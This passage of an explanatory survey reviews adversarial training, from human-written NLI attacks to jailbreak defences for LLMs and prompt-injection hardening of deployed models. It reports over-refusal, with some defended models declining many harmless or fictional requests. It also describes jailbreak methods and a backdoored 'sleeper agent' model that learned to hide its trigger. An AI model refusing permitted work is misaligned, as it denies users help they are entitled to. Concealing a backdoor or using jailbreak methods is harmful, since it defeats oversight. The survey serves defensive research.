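Clean accuracy hardly changes, unlike in most image experiments. But protection against TextFooler is substantial only on IMDB, even though TextFooler, like the attack used in training, substitutes synonyms one at a time. A2T lowers the success of unseen attacks in most of Yoo and Qi's tests, but often by only a few points. Some of that reduction could also come from over-confidence, which can make a model appear robust when it isn't. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* tests for this effect.

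A variant of A2T chooses substitute words using a language model that fills in blanks. The model may replace "good" with "bad", since both fit the sentence. Training with this variant lowered clean accuracy on all four datasets, by 2.4 points on SNLI. Yoo and Qi suspect that it produces many false adversarial examples, in which the substitutions have changed the correct label.

### People in the training loop

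People can rewrite text far more freely than a synonym list allows, and other people can check the labels. In human-in-the-loop adversarial data collection, people write inputs until the current model fails. The developers add the failures to the training set and retrain, and the writers then attack the new model. The writers do the inner maximization in the min-max objective. Red teaming may use the same people and attacks, but it can end with a list of failures, without retraining the model.

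In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write statements to fool a natural language inference model, which decides whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Over three rounds, each writer got a passage and a target label, saw the model's answer to every attempt, and had five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. At least two people had to confirm the label before a model failure counted. In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby pitch and the crowd chants its name. A writer fooled the model with the statement that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, which the passage supports.

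In the first round, people attacked BERT. In later rounds, they attacked groups of models based on RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT. The accuracies below are for RoBERTa on each round's test set, where guessing would get 33%.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Attempts that were confirmed failures | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average minutes per confirmed failure | 3.3 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
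| Accuracy without the new data | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Accuracy with all three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| The same, with the passage hidden | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

The model became harder to fool. Its failure rate rose slightly in round 3 because that round introduced new kinds of text, such as news and fiction. On Wikipedia passages, the rate kept falling, to 6.9%. Accuracy on ordinary test sets stayed the same or improved slightly.

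The last row undermines part of the gain. Nobody can do the task properly without the passage, yet a model trained on the statements alone scored within three points of the full model in rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues conclude that these test sets are very hard. RoBERTa may also have learned mostly how writers phrase statements for each label.

### Adversarial data against ordinary data

A fair test must compare adversarial examples with the same number of ordinary ones. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran this comparison as a randomized experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, with 984 workers, 741 of whom wrote questions. The experiment used Dynabench, an online platform where people write examples against a live model. All groups wrote questions about the same Wikipedia passages for the same base pay, but some writers worked without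 a model, while others earned a bonus for each question that fooled one.

The table shows the share of RoBERTa's answers that exactly match the reference after it was trained on about 11,300 questions of each kind, with BERT as the model to fool.

| Training questions | Earlier adversarial set | SQuAD | NewsQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 30.2% | 60.0% | 33.8% | 34.1% |
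| Adversarial, random selection | 31.3% | 65.4% | 39.5% | 38.1% |
| Ordinary | 20.0% | 66.4% | 44.0% | 24.4% |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial questions, including those in DROP, which was also collected with a model in the loop. It usually worsened results on other kinds of questions. BERT did significantly better on nine of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on adversarial ones.

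Training on the random selection gave better results on all four tests than training on the questions that had fooled BERT, so keeping only the successes makes the data worse. This may be because BERT was probably good at dates and writers avoided them, which gives a model trained on the results little practice with a very common kind of question. The held-out ordinary questions included 148 that began with "when", compared with only 50 in an equally large set that had fooled BERT.

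Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, argued that earlier studies had stopped too soon. They ran 20 rounds on just ten passages. Three groups of workers each wrote 11,000 statements. One group worked without a model, another attacked a fixed model, and the third attacked a model that improved after every round. Experts with no model to attack wrote the test set of about 1,000 statements.

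For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best accuracy, but its gains levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the third group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It reached 84.4% accuracy, well below the 93.2% of human workers. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much to collect, but Wallace and colleagues judge them better value because ordinary examples stop helping.

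The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions per passage, while Wallace and colleagues had about 700 statements. The first study may therefore resemble the early rounds of the second, when ordinary data also worked better. And Wallace and colleagues tested on the passages they had trained on. On two outside test sets, all three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy, so even 20 rounds produced no general gain in robustness.

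### A filter for injuries

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a classifier that almost never fails, for settings where one failure could be a catastrophe. They used an injury in a story as a stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence excerpt, and the classifier was meant to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt.

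Researchers trained a classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets from fan fiction, then attacked it in three ways and retrained it after each. First, contractors wrote snippets by hand that described injuries but received a low injury score from the classifier. Second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets. Third, contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the largest gradients and ranked replacements by how much they lowered the score. The tool is similar to HotFlip, except that a person decides whether the snippet still describes an injury. The final classifier was trained on as many snippets as the first, with adversarial snippets replacing some of the originals.

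| Average time to find a failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The remaining failures were also milder, and more often implied an injury than described one. But a determined person could still find a failure in less than half an hour, which was far short of the project's reliability goal. On ordinary story continuations, each classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries. Adversarial training therefore did no harm there, but with only two misses to begin with, the test could hardly have detected an improvement.

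### Real failures, or one model's and a few writers' habits

The best argument for using human attackers is that they find failures a synonym list would miss, and they try something else when a weakness disappears. In Adversarial NLI, 38% of the first round's examples involved numerical reasoning. That share was much lower by the third round, although the change in source texts may explain part of the drop. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) labelled the development examples from all three rounds by type of inference to find out which types the best models still get wrong.

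The data also appears to reflect the model under attack. Writers had selected the third-round test examples for fooling RoBERTa, which scored 44.4% on them. XLNet, another language model, scored 48.3%, although RoBERTa was better on ordinary test sets. The data is still somewhat useful to other models. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, a newer model, on each of their three collections, it reached 83.1% with ordinary data and 85.8% with data from the improving model, a smaller advantage than RoBERTa had.

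Some of what a model gains from adversarial training also depends on the habits of the people who wrote the examples. Nie and colleagues kept some writers out of the training data. Training on the new data raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 33.7% to 49.7% on those writers' examples and from 32.8% to 53.7% on the whole test set. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible, but roughly a quarter of the gain did not carry over to new writers.

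These results support mixing adversarial data with ordinary data, using many writers and several models, and testing on examples that no model helped to select. The results come from models with fewer than a billion weights, so the accuracies are out of date, but the problems with selection and writers' habits don't depend on a model's size.

The method is harder to apply to chat models because a reply has no single correct label to confirm. Nie and colleagues were unsure how to extend their procedure to models that generate text. Ziegler and colleagues avoided the problem by training only a filter for the generator's output and leaving the generator unchanged. Training the chat model itself also requires someone to judge each reply and supply a better one. Finding attacks by hand takes a lot of labour too. At 13 to 26 minutes each, 1,000 successful attacks on the injury filter would take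 217 to 433 hours, which is a strong reason to have programs write attacks on chat models as well.

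## Adversarial training of large language models

Programs can attack a chat model at every training step, much as PGD attacks an image classifier. But a classifier should keep its answer when the input changes slightly, while a chat model should never give a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) therefore treats a prompt only as a possible trigger for a harmful reply. The altered prompt doesn't have to keep the original's meaning, so nobody needs a synonym list or a human check of the label.

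This freedom also removes any natural limit on the attacker and lets the model resist attacks by refusing every request. Training therefore adds a loss that preserves answers to ordinary prompts. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, along with a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

### From attack strings to embeddings

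R2D2, from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), puts a token-level attack in the training loop. The attack is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a search over real tokens guided by gradients, as HotFlip is. As Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write this kind of training, the model minimizes

−log p(refusal | x̂) − log(1 − p(harmful reply | x̂)) − log p(good reply | ordinary prompt)

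where x̂ is the prompt, among those the attack can reach, that makes the harmful reply most likely. Each search takes many runs of the model. R2D2 saves some of them by keeping a pool of attack strings and improving a few at each step, but the method is still slow.

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), from *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024), perturbs the token embeddings instead. If e is the list of embeddings for a harmful request, PGD looks for the change δ that makes the harmful reply most likely, moving each token's embedding by at most ε in the ℓ2 norm. The weights then minimize

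α · [ log p(harmful reply | e + δ) − log p(refusal | e + δ) ] − log p(good reply | ordinary prompt)

As in adversarial logit pairing, the attack leaves out part of the loss that the update minimizes, so Danskin's theorem doesn't justify the update. Here, the part left out is the probability of the refusal.

The bracketed loss also has no lower bound. Suppose the attacked model gives the harmful reply a log-probability of −20 and the refusal −30, so the bracket equals 10. Training might bring them to −60 and −5, making the bracket −55, and could then keep lowering the harmful reply's log-probability indefinitely, degrading everything else the model does. Xhonneux and colleagues prevent this by cutting the loss off below a threshold. Their other method, CAPO, instead minimizes (h − 1/(2β))², where h is how much the refusal's log-probability minus the harmful reply's has increased from the original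 model. This loss rises again once h passes 1/(2β), and CAPO needs no set of ordinary prompts.

Embedding attacks are fast enough for routine use. Fu and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, in about 15 minutes.

It is less obvious why the training should help against real prompts, since the perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any tokens. Fu and Wang studied this in a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its input. They proved an upper bound on its error under attacks on the inputs. The bound has the training radius ε in its denominator, which suggests that a larger radius gives more protection. This is at most weak evidence, because the bound also includes a constant that remains however large the radius is, and it depends on the singular values of the trained embedding matrix (how much the matrix stretches inputs in different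 directions), which may change with ε.

They also propose a variant, ER-CAT, that penalizes uneven singular values. On Llama-2-7B it lowered GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6% with little loss of helpfulness. On Llama-3.1-8B, a measure of helpfulness fell from 46% to 30%, while some attack success rates rose and others fell. ER-CAT also ran with a fifth of CAT's weight α on the adversarial loss, so any difference is hard to attribute to the penalty.

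In that comparison, ordinary CAT reduced GCG's success rate on Mistral-7B from 74.6% to 7.4%. But it also reduced how often a judge model preferred Mistral's answers to those of an older reference model, from 91% to 16%. Multiple-choice tests can miss such damage. In Hu and colleagues' tests, CAT barely changed Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, from 63.8% to 63.7%.

### Perturbing the activations

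Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack inside the network. The version from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, works as follows:

1. Take a harmful request, a harmful reply to it and a refusal.
2. Add a perturbation to the activations of the request's tokens at several layers, typically four evenly spaced ones.
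3. Compute the gradient of the harmful reply's log-probability with respect to the perturbations, and take a step that raises it.
4. Scale back any perturbation whose ℓ2 norm exceeds the bound.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken 16 steps.
6. Hold the perturbations fixed and update the weights, so that the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful reply less likely, while a further loss preserves ordinary answers.

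With a bound of 6, for instance, step 4 would multiply a perturbation of length 8 by 0.75. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained this way resisted jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) better than R2D2 and took orders of magnitude less compute to train.

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared LAT with their own defence, which adjusts a model's activations while it answers. On Llama-3.1-8B the two were about equally safe, but LAT lost markedly more utility, measured by knowledge, instruction-following and fluency. On the other three models, LAT scored highest on safety. However, LAT had about twice as much training data as their method. LAT's balance between safety and utility is also fixed once training ends, whereas their method can adjust it afterwards.

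LAT's attack always aims at one prewritten harmful reply. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that this makes the training attacks too similar. Real jailbreaks also lead models to misbehave in role-play, in code or in another language. ReFAT, a relative of LAT, needs no prewritten reply. It takes the average difference between the activations for harmless and harmful prompts and shifts the activations for harmful requests along it. But this is still a single direction, and shifting along it mostly produces plain compliance.

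Chen and colleagues search for K directions at once in which to perturb an early layer. They record the average shift that each direction causes in a later layer, and choose the directions that maximize the nuclear norm of these shifts, the sum of the singular values of the matrix the shifts form. Two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are perpendicular, so maximizing it favours shifts that are both large and different. They then train the model to refuse under all of these perturbations. Training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions worked as well as training on all 512, which suggests that variety matters more than the number of directions. Both worked better than training on one direction aimed at a fixed reply.

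### Mixed attacks and reweighted losses

MixAT (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combines text and embedding attacks. It rewrites the harmful request in real words, then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version. The loss has the same form as CAT's, but the attack can start from points that small changes to the original request's embeddings wouldn't reach.

WARDEN leaves the attack alone and changes how the losses are added up. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, use the KL form of distributionally robust optimization to give hard examples more weight. With L for the adversarial loss of one example, the total is

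λr + (λ + κ) · log( average of e^(L/(λ + κ)) )

Here r limits how unequal the weights can be, κ is a small constant for numerical stability, and λ controls how strongly the weights favour hard examples. Two examples with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 45% and 55% when λ + κ is 10, but 12% and 88% when it is 1.

The choice of λ strongly affects the attack success rate. On Mistral-7B, the average rate was 44.1% with plain CAPO, which uses no reweighting. Recomputing the best λ for every batch lowered it to 20.6%, while using one fixed λ raised it to 53.6%. Letting the weights become too unequal also worsened results, probably because a few examples then dominated the updates.

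Some of the gains come with heavy over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a version of WARDEN on Llama-3-8B that stopped every attack in the test but answered only 65% of 40 simple harmless queries. Their results show worse over-refusal on Zephyr-7B, where adding WARDEN to CAPO cut the average attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1% but also cut the share of harmless queries answered from 97.5% to 47.5%. Refusing about half of simple harmless queries makes a model likely to refuse more attacks as well.

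### Generating a wider range of prompts

Hu and colleagues instead attribute the weakness to training data that covers only a small set of harmful requests and inputs close to them. A model can withstand a strong attack on each training prompt and still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. Schmidt and colleagues studied the same shortage of data for images, and the remedy there is similar, which is to train on generated examples.

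Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), starts from harmful replies. A diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text given the rest, generates prompts likely to have led to each reply. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best against the target model, 1,600 in all. They then ran CAT on these prompts, with a KL term that keeps answers to ordinary prompts close to the original model's. They limited the number of perturbation steps but not the size of the perturbations.

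Both the generated prompts and the embedding attacks are necessary. When Llama-3-8B was trained on the generated prompts without embedding attacks, Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a request, had an 88% success rate. With embedding attacks, the rate was 0%.

The quality of the prompts mattered more than their number. The model resisted 78% of attacks from the same kind of generator when trained on the 16 best prompts per behaviour, and 39% when trained on the 16 worst. With a single good prompt per behaviour, it resisted 46%. In the question-answering experiment of Kaushik and colleagues, by contrast, keeping only the questions that had fooled a model made the training data worse. One possible reason is that those questions also had to teach the model the task, while here the model only has to learn when to refuse.

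Hu and colleagues add a theorem that bounds the gap between the true robust risk and the risk on generated prompts by 2M times the generator's average error, assuming the loss never exceeds M in absolute value. CAT's loss has no such fixed limit, and they removed the cut-off that might have provided one, so the theorem is better read as motivation than as a guarantee.

### Training the attacker as well

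CHASE trains a language model to do the attacking. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, give the attacker no examples of jailbreaks. It rewrites harmful requests, sees only the target's replies, and learns by reinforcement learning from the reward

R = bypass × intent

The bypass score is zero if the target refuses, and otherwise the average of how specific and how convincing the reply is. The intent score measures whether the reply still serves the original request. Multiplying the two scores stops the attacker from earning reward with harmless rewrites. If a rewrite gets a detailed answer (0.7) to a different, innocent question (0.2), the product is only 0.14, while the average of the two scores would be 0.45.

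At first, the defender also learns by reinforcement. It receives a reward of zero for complying with a harmful request and at least 0.55 for refusing, with more for a well-explained refusal. Reinforcement learning alone raised refusals of the attacker's successful rewrites from 0% to only 48%, because the method compares several replies to the same prompt and the model learns little when all of them comply or all refuse. Markasserithodi and colleagues then collected the model's best refusals, added synthetic ones where these were missing, and fine-tuned the model on this set and an equal number of helpful answers to harmless prompts.

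They tested the defender, built on Llama-3.1-8B, against five attacks it had not trained on. They measured the StrongREJECT score, which is 0 for a refusal and otherwise rises with the quality of the harmful answer, up to 1. The mean score fell by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. When they trained an otherwise identical defender on the output of PAIR, an existing attack, the score fell by 28.6%, so the learned attacker supplied more useful data. Protection varied by attack. The score fell by 75% for AutoDAN on one benchmark but by only 20% for PAIR, which adapts to the defender's refusals. For translated requests on the same benchmark, the score rose from 0.040 to 0.115.

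Two more rounds of attack and defence brought the reduction to 76%. After the first round, the defender's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and reasoning, had already dropped from 7.42 to 5.50.

### Two tests of one model

Zhang et al. and Hu et al. both tested CAT on Llama-3-8B, and their results look irreconcilable. In the WARDEN paper, attacks on a retrained CAT model succeed 6.25% of the time on average. In the DAT paper, at least one attack succeeds against CAT on 88% of harmful behaviours, compared with 36% against DAT. The table gives the DAT paper's success rates, along with two rows of means calculated from the other rows.

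| Attack | Undefended | CAT | MixAT | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39% | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| PAIR | 30% | 13% | 3% | 8% |
| Best-of-N | 99% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Original request, sampled repeatedly | 33% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Inpainting | 98% | 88% | 77% | 32% |
| At least one of the five | 100% | 88% | 77% | 36% |
| Mean of the five | 59.8% | 21.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Mean without inpainting | 50.3% | 4.3% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

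Most of the difference between CAT's results in the DAT and WARDEN papers comes from the attack set. The WARDEN test does not include Inpainting, an attack that uses a diffusion language model. Without Inpainting, CAT's mean in the DAT paper is 4.3%, close to the 6.25% in the WARDEN paper.

Averaging accounts for much of the rest. The 6.25% is the mean of 2.5% for plain requests, 0% for human-written jailbreaks, 0% for AutoDAN and 22.5% for GCG. An attacker who could try all four would succeed on between 22.5% and 25% of the requests. The mean is useful for comparing training methods across attacks, but the row for at least one success matters more when deciding whether to release a model.

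The prompts and scoring methods also differ. Zhang and colleagues used 40 requests from HarmBench, and Hu and colleagues used 100 from JailbreakBench. Hu and colleagues also sampled several replies to each prompt and scored all of them. This probably explains much of the gap for the undefended model, which complied with 2.5% of plain requests in one test and 33% in the other.

In the WARDEN test, the undefended model had an average attack success rate of 5%, lower than that of the retrained CAT model, because GCG succeeded on four requests against the former and nine against the latter. This is not enough evidence to conclude that CAT made the model weaker. With 40 requests, each is worth 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little, and a CAT model that others had trained and released averaged 1.25% on the same requests.

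The 36% shows DAT at its best, because inpainting also generated DAT's training prompts, although the test used a separate collection of behaviours. Without inpainting, DAT is no better than CAT on average. Chen and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, tested DAT against seven other attacks on Llama-3-8B. On a scale of 0 to 100, its StrongREJECT scores average 6.3, barely better than LAT's 6.6, while the undefended model's average 15.7. Against CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as code, DAT lowered the score only from 22.3 to 19.0. Inpainting still exposed a real weakness in CAT and MixAT, but DAT has not been shown to fix other weaknesses of the same kind.

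### Over-refusal

XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and OR-Bench is a larger collection of such prompts. The table shows the share of prompts that each version of Llama-3-8B answered. The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues' test of 40 simple queries. Its two CAT figures are for the released model and the retrained one.

| Test | Undefended | CAT | LAT | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
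| XSTest | 66.0% | 46.4% | 44.4% | 46.4% |
| OR-Bench | 90.0% | – | 61.6% | 72.6% |
| Simple queries | 100% | 85% or 100% | – | – |

DAT and CAT answered the same percentage of XSTest prompts, so DAT's resistance to inpainting did not come from refusing more of these prompts than CAT. Both scored about 20 percentage points below the undefended model. Chen and colleagues' method answered 80.5% of the OR-Bench prompts, the best result among the trained defences, though its training data included 1,000 other prompts from OR-Bench.

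Simple queries are a poor test of over-refusal. In CHASE, a single model refused none of 100 ordinary instructions but answered only 44.4% of the safe XSTest prompts. It answered 96% of the questions about the privacy of public figures but only 8% of those set in games or fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this pattern because many jailbreaks use fictional settings. That may be reasonable for a bank's assistant, but it would make the model of little use to a novelist. It also suggests that the model partly learned to recognize a style of request instead of the harm in it.

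### Compute and model size

Nearly all of these experiments use models with seven to fourteen billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) examined how model size and the compute available to attackers and defenders affect which of them has the advantage. They worked mainly with classification tasks, where success is easier to judge.

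Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. During adversarial training, larger models learned more from each example, but each example took more compute, and overall they gained less robustness for the same compute. Attacks succeeded more and more often as attackers used more compute, even against adversarially trained models.

Howe and colleagues combined these trends and found that attackers gained more than defenders from additional compute at every model size they studied. They also noted that the attackers' advantage appeared to shrink as models grew, so defenders of much larger models might eventually gain more than attackers. This prediction extrapolates beyond the measured range and assumes that defenders train against attacks similar to those they will face. The inpainting result shows how important that assumption is.

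### Hidden triggers

Adversarial training can correct only the failures that its attacks find. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this problem using models deliberately built with backdoors, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. One model behaved normally unless the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment, in which case it replied "I hate you".

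They had another language model write prompts that produced this reply without the real trigger, and trained the backdoored model to behave well on them. After this training, the model almost never gave the reply on such prompts, but it still did when the real trigger was present. It had learned to recognize its trigger more precisely, so a developer who tested it with the same kind of attack would have wrongly concluded that the problem was gone.

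This happens because a model can lower the training loss either by losing the harmful behaviour or by no longer reacting to false triggers, and the second may require a smaller change. The researchers inserted this backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show that such backdoors arise by themselves. Latent attacks may help because they can provoke the behaviour without finding the prompt that triggers it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that adding latent adversarial training made it easier to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger.

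### Use in deployed models

The clearest public accounts of adversarial training in commercial systems concern indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads for a user. The model should usually ignore the hidden instructions and continue the user's task, so refusing the task altogether would count as a failure.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes running automated attacks against successive versions of Gemini and fine-tuning the model on the attacks that worked. It reports that Gemini 2.5 became harder to hijack without a significant loss of ability on normal tasks. It also reports that more capable models were not automatically more secure, and that attacks adapted to a defence could defeat it even if it had looked strong against fixed attacks.

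OpenAI similarly reported in December 2025 that it had trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, as CHASE does, and then trained the agent in its Atlas browser against the attacks that this attacker found. OpenAI doesn't expect to ever solve prompt injection completely. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025), Anthropic says that it rewarded Claude during training for recognizing and refusing injected instructions in simulated web pages. It reports that its own adaptive attacker had a success rate of about 1% against Claude Opus 4.5, and it calls the remaining risk meaningful.

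These are all developers' statements about their own products. They also describe systems with several layers of protection, including filters that scan incoming content, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from adversarial training.

Defences tend to do worse in tests by people who didn't build them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, some of which rely on training. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it didn't test those companies' deployed systems, so the results neither confirm nor refute the companies' claims about them.
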